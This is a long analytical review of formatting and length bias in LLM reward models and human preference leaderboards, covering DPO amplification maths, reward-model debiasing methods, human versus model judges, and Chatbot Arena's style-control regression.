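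$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{formatted})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{formatted})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})} \times \exp(b/\beta)$$

So the bonus multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by $\exp(b/\beta)$.

If raters choose the formatted version of an answer 55% of the time, the bonus $b$ is about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, $\exp(b/\beta)$ is about 7.4. A starting model that formats 20% of its answers has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 7.4 gives about 1.86, which means the model would format 65% of its answers. With $\beta = 1$, the same preference would raise the share only to 23%.

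Repeated rounds make the effect larger. In iterative DPO the researchers reset the reference model at the start of each round, so the penalty applied only to the distance from the previous round's model. If each of three rounds reached its optimum, the odds of a formatted answer would multiply by 7.4 each time, and the share of formatted answers would rise from 20% to 99% even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

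The calculation assumes that the rewards for content are equal, or at least vary in the same way among formatted and plain answers. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training usually stops earlier. Zhang and colleagues started PPO with a penalty of only 0.01, at which a 0.20 bonus should in theory make the model format practically every answer. Yet only 46.9% of the PPO model's answers contained lists after one pass over the data. DPO on best-and-worst pairs fits the formula less closely because it uses the ranking of the answers and ignores the size of the score gap.

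The twin-test win rates also don't belong in this formula, because they don't measure the size of the score gap. Only a share of raters' choices, like the 55% in the example, translates into a bonus.

Whether this amplification is a fault depends on how much readers' preferences vary by request. If 55% of readers prefer the formatted version of every answer, always formatting pleases more people than any other fixed policy. But the 55% could be an average over very different requests. Readers might want lists for 90% of recipes and 20% of personal questions, with the two kinds of request equally common. A reward model that learned this distinction would favor lists mainly for recipes, while one that learned a flat bonus for formatting would push the assistant toward lists everywhere, including in answers to personal questions, where most readers dislike them. Formatting inflation is much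 easier to explain with a flat bonus. The twin test is a reasonable check for one, though it doesn't report results by type of request.

### A separate score for formatting

The obvious remedy is to delete every pair in which either answer contains the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tried this for bold text and lists together and lost 57% of their data. The loss was large because lists are common and a single list in either answer removes the pair. In one version of UltraFeedback, 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected answers contain a list. If the two are independent, about 53% of pairs contain at least one list.

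The alternative that they tested, in the 2025 version, adapts an earlier method for length bias. The reward model gets two outputs, or heads. One is meant to score quality ($r^A$) and the other formatting ($r^D$), and training fits their sum to the raters' choices. An extra penalty keeps the two apart:

$$L_C = |\rho(r^A, n)| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing $L_C$ pushes the quality score's correlation with $n$ toward zero and the format score's correlation with $n$ as high as possible. After training, a developer can discard the format head and train the assistant on the quality head alone.

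Bold text is so rare that many batches contained none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is meaningless. The researchers fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained it and skipping the penalty for the rest. Before the fix, removing the bias toward bold cut the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. After the fix, accuracy was 98.0%.

The accuracy figures come from RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The researchers first removed test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

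| Training | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Deleting 57% of pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Both remedies removed nearly all the measured bias, but deletion made the reward model worse at everything else. The two-headed model stayed about as accurate as before and improved on reasoning.

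The paper almost certainly names the wrong head in its description of this test. It says that the evaluation uses only $r^D$, the format head, but win rates close to 50% make sense only for $r^A$. The penalty trains $r^D$ to rise with formatting, so it should score the formatted twin higher nearly every time. The wording is the same in the later preprint and the published version, and the first preprint doesn't include the two-headed model.

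Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias, because the reward model without planted pairs still chose bold 57.5% of the time. With 200 pairs, that is barely outside the margin of error around 50%, and in the table above a reward model trained after a similar deletion chose bold 49% of the time. Lost accuracy is a much stronger argument against deletion than leftover bias.

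When the researchers used the corrected reward model to rank existing assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places and Llama 3 70B moved down three. But they didn't train a new assistant on it, so the study doesn't show how much less formatting such an assistant would produce.

### Later attempts to remove the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They used the same recipe, with 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs. Correlation captures only linear relationships, so they penalized any dependence between formatting and the reward model's internal state. A small classifier tries to predict from that state which answer is more formatted, and the reward model is trained to minimize the information the classifier can use. The win rates were 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists.

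Li and colleagues' work isn't an independent replication of the original bias. Their baseline figures match Zhang's to the decimal, so they probably copied them rather than rerunning the experiments. They say they built their own reward model on Llama 3.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3. Their model scored higher than the two-headed model on hard chat, safety and reasoning, but the newer base model could account for some of the difference.

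Most later work uses another test, RM-Bench, where the two answers differ in correctness as well as style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper, illustrates the problem such a test is meant to detect with a question about the fastest way to become an electrician in the US. The better answer is a few plain sentences about a diploma, an apprenticeship and a licensing exam. The worse one suggests a degree in electrical engineering, in a numbered list with sub-points, and a reward model that gives formatting too much weight might choose it.

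RM-Bench has three versions of every answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both, so the gap between the two scores roughly measures bias toward elaborate style. That gap combines the effects of length and Markdown, though, because only one of the three Hard pairings compares Markdown with plain text at the same level of detail.

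Some of the new methods don't retrain the reward model. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing. They generated 500 answers with and without Markdown and looked for features that consistently reacted to it. One responded to the double asterisks around bold text. Switching off the ten strongest features raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average across six reward models and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. A cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, not far above guessing in most cases.

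Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead looked for neurons whose activity tracked any of five style features, including bold text, and fixed each one, fewer than 2% of all neurons, at its typical value. Accuracy on the pairs chosen to test bold text didn't change at all, but this is very weak evidence that the method failed, because the group where the worse answer had more bold may have contained only three pairs. Every score in that group was exactly 100% or 66.67%.

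In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving more weight to each preference pair in the training data would change a reward model's Easy and Hard scores. They then reweighted the pairs accordingly and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The method required no new pairs, and the weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family.

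The table compares one result from each method. The last row is a purely length-based correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Method and reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, on Tülu 3 8B | 91.9% → 86.4% | 33.9% → 44.2% | 58.0 → 42.2 |
| Fixed neurons, on GRM 2B | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% | 41.0 → 38.6 |
| Reweighted pairs, on Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 45.2 → 17.0 |
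| Length correction, on FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% | 38.6 → −20.4 |

The last row has by far the largest gain on Hard, but it's an overcorrection. The reward model now does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, so it has started to favor short, plain answers for their style. A gain on Hard alone therefore doesn't show that a method works. The reweighting result is also somewhat weaker evidence, because Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's own Easy and Hard scores as the target. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

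Companies more commonly deal with the problem by collecting and filtering much more data. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and their reward models do very well on RM-Bench. But in *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested one of the smaller models in that series on votes from Chatbot Arena, using cases where people had preferred the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. The model scored the preferred answer higher only 22.9% of the time. Adjusting the weights of its final scoring layer raised this to 39.65%, which is still below the 50% expected by chance.

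Looking only at cases where people voted for the shorter answer makes the reward model seem somewhat worse than it is, because some people vote carelessly and the longer answer was sometimes better. But careless voting alone can't explain a figure as low as 22.9%, especially as another reward model in the same test, InternLM2 7B, agreed with the voters 50.7% of the time before any correction and 69.55% after it.

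## Human judges compared with model judges

Scoring lists above prose is an error in a reward model only if people don't want the lists. All the judges in Zhang and colleagues' twin test were models, including GPT-4 Turbo. To learn whether model judges exaggerate a mild human preference for lists, researchers have to show people and models the same pairs of answers.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

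In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model judges on length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, lists and jargon, they had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it. The judges compared the two rewrites without seeing the original, so that both versions would contain some of the small unrequested changes GPT-4o tends to make when it rewrites text.

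Three people from the US or UK voted on each pair, and the majority decided. For the vagueness pairs, the researchers voted themselves because the questions were about their own field. The model judges were four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, and three general language models.

The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and the human majority did so about equally often. The two disagreed on only about 13% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. People were split about evenly on flattery, but the general language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

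Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on examples in which the list version lost. The models then chose lists about 10 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The comparison used 100 pairs, so that rise could be due to chance. Still, it illustrates a risk of treating every preference for formatting as an error, which is that the correction can move a reward model away from what people choose.

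The true human preference for lists may be weaker than 89.5%, partly because that figure is based on majority votes. If each rater has a 75% chance of choosing the list, a majority of three will choose it 84% of the time. The published agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 42% of the list pairs, so at most about 77% of individual votes went to the list. The instructions also told raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, which may have made the lists more noticeable.

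The appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure from an answer should be. This is probably a copying error, because raters are unlikely to have favored one version so strongly if both had kept their lists.

Like the twin test, this test ignores the size of the score gap, so it could miss reward models that exaggerate a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 77% preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 points. A reward model that gave lists a 3-point bonus would pick the same winners as one that gave them 1.2 points, but training on its scores would push an assistant toward lists much more strongly.

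A smaller study, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), found a much milder human preference. It compared answers in Markdown with the same content in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 pairs with the formatting displayed, and five language models judged the same pairs.

| Judge | Chose the Markdown version |
|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
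| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five models are biased, because they chose Markdown much more often than the two human judges did. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would produce, and their combined rate of choosing Markdown has a margin of error of 13 points. Two people are too few to represent the public, especially when one of them designed the study.

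The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Bharadwaj used short questions such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", which are naturally answered with a list. A fifth of the questions in Soumik's full set asked for creative writing.

### Votes in the middle of a conversation

In both studies, people judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that uses people's own questions. Registered users chat with whichever model they choose in Scale's app. Occasionally the app offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, the model they were using and another model answer their latest message, with the models' names hidden. They can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation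 continues from the winner.

Scale has a commercial interest because it sells labelled training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Its policy forbids giving outsiders the votes behind the ranking, but allows it to supply very similar data after 60 days. Because Scale sells data on human preferences, it also benefits when developers treat those preferences as the measure of a good model. This is more reason for caution about the ranking than about the finding that people like formatting, from which Scale has less to gain.

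An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties presumably making up the rest. Some of this advantage may come from better models writing longer answers. Scale therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for length, the number of Markdown elements and loading time. All three were positively associated with winning.

Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so the loading time result probably means that slow answers were better in some way the model didn't measure, or that people assumed they were. The same could be true of long or heavily formatted answers.

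Scale reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's impossible to tell whether its users care about Markdown as much as anonymous voters do. Changes in rank give a rough idea of the size. Correcting for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often answered without any, from ninth place to fifth, and correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Anonymous votes show similar preferences, except on lists. In a blog analysis of 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Andy Liu (2026) found that word count was the best predictor of the winner among 11 style features, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Extra bullet points slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning. Scale counts all Markdown elements together, so its model can't show whether its users also prefer bold text to bullets.

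Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found a similar pattern in about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. They accounted for which models were competing, and for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. The increase for lists was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

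This result can be consistent with raters choosing lists in nearly nine out of ten of Bharadwaj's pairs, because the two studies measure different things. Bharadwaj's raters saw the same content twice, so they had little to judge except the layout. On Compar:IA, one answer may be wrong or miss the point. The comparison there is also often between an answer with eight list items and one with twelve, and people who prefer a list to no list may not care about four extra items.

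### Preferences that change with the question

An average also hides differences between requests. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, estimated these from Chatbot Arena votes with a discrete-choice model, a method that economists use to infer what buyers value from what they pick. In simplified form, the value of an answer to a voter is

$$U = \beta(p) \cdot X + q + \varepsilon$$

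Here $X$ lists the answer's measured features, such as bold phrases, list items and reading difficulty, $q$ is the model's general quality, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The weights $\beta(p)$ depend on the prompt $p$, so a table can add value for one prompt and nothing for another. Caoui represents each prompt as a set of numbers that capture its meaning, so similar prompts get similar weights. The voter picks the answer with the higher value, or "both bad" if neither is good enough.

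Bold text, tables and lists added the most value when people were looking for information or practical guidance. Voters tended to like complex language in answers about mathematics and code, but to dislike it in most practical guidance.

Caoui also reports that between the summer of 2024 and April to July 2025, the average number of bold phrases per answer rose from 6.2 to 18.0, and the average number of bullet points from 5.0 to 14.5. The share of answers with an emoji rose from 2% to 15%. Answers grew 77% longer, but bold text and bullets still became about 60% denser.

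People asking more questions that suit formatting cannot fully explain the increase in bold text. Practical guidance was the fastest-growing topic, but it rose only from 10% to 19% of English-language comparisons. Even if every bold phrase had come from those answers, the change in topics would have slightly less than doubled the average number of bold phrases, which in fact nearly tripled. The models must have been formatting answers to similar kinds of request more heavily, though the two periods also compare different sets of models.

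On Compar:IA, too, the effect of formatting seems to depend on the task. Bold text was most strongly linked to winning in requests for advice (39% higher odds) and summaries (35%), and less strongly in writing tasks (15%). For translations, the estimate was negative but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Lists were clearly linked to winning only in explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keywords without checking how accurate the sorting was, so small differences between tasks aren't reliable.

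Model judges can make some of the same distinctions. In Soumik's larger set of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Each of these results comes from only 20 comparisons, but they suggest that a judge needn't add the same bonus for formatting everywhere. In the earlier calculation, a uniform bonus was the most likely to cause formatting inflation.

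*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that people chatting about code preferred answers that fitted their particular problem without too much explanation, while those editing code cared more about structure and readability. Model judges weighed these qualities differently from people, and these differences varied by task.

### What raters choose and what readers understand

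Raters cast all these votes soon after seeing two answers. A rater may choose a list they would tire of after a month, or would understand less well than a paragraph.

Quick judgments can be poor even on basic matters. For *Style Over Substance*, published at the COLING conference in 2025, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

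The crowd workers' ratings imply that a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer about 58% of the time. For the more educated group, the figure is about 31%, though it rests on a much smaller sample. GPT-4 rated the correct short answer above the long one with major errors but below a long one with several minor errors. These results show that many raters reward an answer for looking thorough without checking it. Headings and bullets could easily make an answer look more thorough, though none of these comparisons tested Markdown.

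*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports from eye movements that people gave more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest, and spent more time on the early part as answers grew longer. If raters read the end less carefully, a tidy layout may influence their judgment of that part more than the words do.

There is almost no evidence about what users like over weeks. Zilinskas and colleagues come closest, with votes from longer conversations. In their analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after one message, but only 7% higher odds after two or more. People may stop being impressed by bold text once they know more about how each model answers, or the longer conversations may have involved different tasks, since users chose whether to continue. Showdown can't settle whether people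 tire of formatting either, because about 60% of its participants made three or fewer comparisons.

Whether formatting helps readers understand is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from education. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. The studies examined signalling, the use of headings, emphasis or visual pointers to show learners what matters and how the material is organized. On average, signalling helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems, and they reported less mental effort.

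This evidence supports formatting, but it applies best to a few well-chosen signals. The average answer in Caoui's 2025 data had 18 bold phrases in nearly 1,000 tokens, roughly one every 40 words. At that density, bold text can't do much to highlight the main point. The meta-analysis also doesn't show whether readers learn more from a list than from a paragraph with the same content.

Research on chatbots sometimes assumes that structure helps. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) counted about 22 headings, list items and bold phrases per ChatGPT answer and used the count as a measure of clarity. In *Auto-Slides* (2025), 24 researchers said that slides with bullet points and figures helped their understanding more than a chat with a language model did. The study didn't test their understanding, and the figures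 may have helped more than the bullets.

No published experiment appears to have given people the same answer from an assistant as a list and as prose, then measured reading time, recall or comprehension.

### The case for formatting and the case against it

Without such tests, the best argument for formatting is that people often don't read answers from start to finish. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) notes in its review of earlier eye-tracking work that skimming is very common because it saves time. Someone who wants to know only whether a visa requires a photograph can find that line in a list without reading the rest. Numbered steps suit instructions, like those on Gruber's page, and tables suit comparisons. Three phone plans with four features each involve twelve facts, and a reader of prose has to hold several in mind to see which plan is cheapest.

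Formatting can also make an answer more accessible. Many blind people use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud and let them jump from heading to heading. The jumping works only if the app turns the Markdown symbols into real headings. Emojis can make listening harder, because a screen reader may announce the name of every one, including a check mark at the start of each line.

The case against formatting is strongest for explanations, arguments and personal advice, where a list can lose the connections between points, as in the example of the closed bridge. A reader who skims may not notice that the connections are missing. Formatting can also make a weak answer look organized, so a reader may feel well informed after learning very little and vote for the list.

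An experiment could test both arguments. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an answer as a list or as prose, then test them the next day on individual facts and the reasons connecting them. If formatting mainly helps people find and remember things, the list group should do better on the facts and no worse on the reasons. If it hides missing logic, the list group should do worse on the reasons, even if more of them said they preferred their version.

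## Chatbot Arena's correction for length and formatting

An answer may win a vote on Chatbot Arena because of its content, length or layout. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. The underlying numbers also help test whether benchmark incentives caused the growth in formatting.

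### From votes to scores

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. In April 2025, Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

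A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore estimates all the scores together with the Bradley–Terry formula, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* writes as a logistic regression. For vote $i$, the vector $X_i$ has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The outcome $Y_i$ is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses:

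$$P(Y_i = 1) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta$ holds one score per model, so $X_i^\top \beta$ is just the left model's score minus the right model's. Writing $p_i$ for the predicted probability, the fitted scores are those that minimize the average error over all $n$ votes:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, Y_i \log p_i + (1-Y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

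The less likely the scores made a vote's result, the more that vote adds to the error. Leaderboards usually scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

### Adding length and Markdown

Style control adds four features to the same regression: the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items.

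$$P(Y_i = 1) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma)$$

$Z_i$ holds the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each difference. Each one starts as a ratio, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the counts for the two answers:

$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

LMSYS divides by the total because 20 extra tokens hardly matter in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. The ratio is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. LMSYS then rescales the ratios so that one unit is one standard deviation.

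The ratio is a cruder measure of formatting. If one answer has no list items, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one or twenty, but twelve items against eight gives only 0.2. The weight for lists therefore depends heavily on whether an answer has a list at all.

If a model beats a rival 60% of the time with answers one standard deviation longer, it would be expected to win 54% of the time with answers of equal length. The 60% win rate is a lead of 0.405 in log-odds (about 70 points), and subtracting LMSYS's weight for length, 0.249, leaves 0.156 (about 27 points).

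The regression can separate style from quality only because the difference in style between two models' answers varies from question to question. If one model's answers were always exactly twice as long as another's, the votes between them wouldn't reveal whether it won because of length or quality. The weight for length reflects whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual. Style control then applies that weight to the models' usual differences in length. This is reasonable, but the questions that draw unusually long answers may be unusual in other ways too.

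LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with only Markdown, and with only length. Each percentage is the chance that an answer wins if it is one standard deviation ahead on the given feature and the two models are otherwise equal.

| Feature | All four | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (56.2%) | – | 0.267 (56.6%) |
| List items | 0.031 (50.8%) | 0.111 (52.8%) | – |
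| Headings | 0.024 (50.6%) | 0.044 (51.1%) | – |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 (50.5%) | 0.056 (51.4%) | – |

### Whether voters reward lists or the length that comes with them

Lists appear to help noticeably when the regression leaves out length. Adding length cuts their weight by nearly three quarters, from 0.111 to 0.031, probably because answers with more lists are also longer and voters mostly reward the length. If so, a company that released whichever version won the most votes would end up with more lists even if voters were almost indifferent to them.

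This explanation requires answers with more lists to be longer on average. If answers with one standard deviation more lists are $\delta$ standard deviations longer, leaving length out of the model adds about $0.249\,\delta$ to the weight for lists. Raising the weight from 0.031 to 0.111 takes a $\delta$ of about 0.32. This moderate correlation is plausible, because every extra list item adds words.

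The other regressions fit too. If each kind of Markdown also rose by about 0.32 standard deviations with length, the weight for length alone should be about 0.27, and LMSYS found 0.267. The post doesn't report the actual overlap between length and Markdown, so this only checks whether the numbers are consistent.

Even so, some of the effect that the regression attributes to length may be due to lists. A model may include eight items in a list where it would have mentioned three in a paragraph. In that case the list caused the extra length, and a developer who trained the model to write lists would gain more votes than the coefficient of 0.031 would predict.

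The French votes on Compar:IA show a similar decline. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more list items raised the odds of winning by 16.8% when they considered lists alone. Accounting for headings, bold text, code blocks and emojis reduced this to 6.6%, and adding length and measures of language reduced it to 1.7%. Most of the drop came before length was added, so the estimate for lists alone also reflects the bold text and headings that accompany them.

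A newer experiment produced a conflicting result for lists. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then collected blind votes on the results at an AI conference and online. After the first round, the agents received the votes on their own models and trained them further. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
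|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Lists kept a substantial weight in both rounds after the regression accounted for length. An answer with one standard deviation more list items would win about 57% of the time in the first round and 56% in the second. The low ends of the intervals for both estimates are above LMSYS's figure.

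These estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the effect of bold text disappeared between rounds, so the exact values aren't very reliable. The models were also unusual. One gave a median answer of 61 tokens in the first round, and a reader may well prefer a short list to a bare sentence. Lists may have been so common among the polished assistants on Arena in 2024 that one more made little difference. LMSYS's result is good evidence about those assistants, but it doesn't establish that people are indifferent to lists in general.

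### How the 2024 ranking changed

The correction moved some well-known models a long way. These are the overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
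| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models could share a rank in 2024, and five of the models LMSYS listed were tied for sixth place before the correction. Arena now gives each model its own rank and reports the uncertainty as a range of possible ranks.

Grok-2-mini fell furthest, by 12 places. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell seven, from 11th to 18th, and GPT-4o-mini fell five. Small models like Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini can probably learn the layout of a larger model's answers more easily than its knowledge, which would explain why style had raised their rankings. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first under every version of the correction, though length and Markdown may have won it some votes.

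Claude 3 Opus rose further when LMSYS corrected for Markdown alone than when it corrected for both Markdown and length, even though length influences voters most. Without length in the regression, the weights for Markdown also include part of the effect of length. The correction then overcorrects in favor of models that use little Markdown, and adding length reduces that excess.

On a subset of harder prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The new ranking matched that experience better, but this is only weak evidence that the correction works, because the same impression had prompted it.

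### Emojis and a cheerful tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. They had a Gemini model sort the answers in each chat into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They also ran a version without length and Markdown.

| Feature | With length and Markdown | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
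| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Emojis had almost no effect, while a cheerful tone helped a little. The weights for length (0.2381), headings (0.0290), lists (0.0201) and bold text (0.0135) were close to those from 2024. Grok 3 and Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

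Tone looks far more important in raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure includes any advantage they had in length or quality. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because users had often asked the model to insult them, with prompts like "Roast me".

Emojis probably had little effect here, although an average weight near zero could mask a real effect if emojis were rare. Suppose that in 10% of votes only one of the two answers has an emoji, and that Chen and colleagues scaled emojis like the other features. If the two answers were otherwise equal, the one with the emoji would win 49.7% of those votes.

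The larger problem is that the tone ratings may include part of any reward for emojis. Chen and colleagues told the Gemini model to judge "emotional expression", and it is likely to rate an answer full of party-popper emojis as very positive. The French study did not measure tone, and it found that one standard deviation more emojis raised the odds of winning slightly, by 3.3%. The effect was larger in writing tasks (11.5%, in an analysis of formatting alone) and close to zero in explanations (0.9%).

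Neither study gives a company much reason to add emojis to win votes. Emojis more plausibly spread along with a friendly manner that voters did like, or because developers chose them for other reasons. The increase in emojis that OpenAI announced in January 2025 would be an odd way to seek a higher Arena rank, unless the company overestimated how much voters liked them.

### Quality that looks like style

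*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a paper on building tests from Arena's prompts, describes the goal of style control as finding what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. Users don't see answers matched this way, so Arena has to estimate these preferences from votes on answers that differ in many ways at once.

LMSYS acknowledged that long answers may win because they are better. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If the regression attributes the whole advantage to length, it penalizes the model for showing its reasoning.

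RSI Arena contains a clear case where longer answers were probably better. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took its model, which had given those 61-token answers, and trained it further on the votes. The model's median answer length rose to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled score went from 207 points below a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 points below. The correction should have removed most of the benefit of length alone, so some of the remaining gain probably came from more complete answers. However, a formula this simple may not fully correct for such a large change in length.

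The same experiment shows that a corrected rank can be far from what people choose. In the second round, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and NVIDIA's reference model scored about the same after style control, at 1,061 and 1,054 points. But when Huang and colleagues arranged 65 extra comparisons between the two, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the other model 18 times. Some of those comparisons used web search and didn't count toward the scores. The uncorrected result is more useful for someone deciding which assistant people would rather read.

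Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting for formatting brings a ranking closer to other measures of ability. They compared the original and corrected Compar:IA rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes, such as science questions and programming tasks. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less with each of them, although none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. On the broadest measure, an index combining many benchmarks, the rank correlation for 38 matched models was 0.717 before the correction and 0.703 after.

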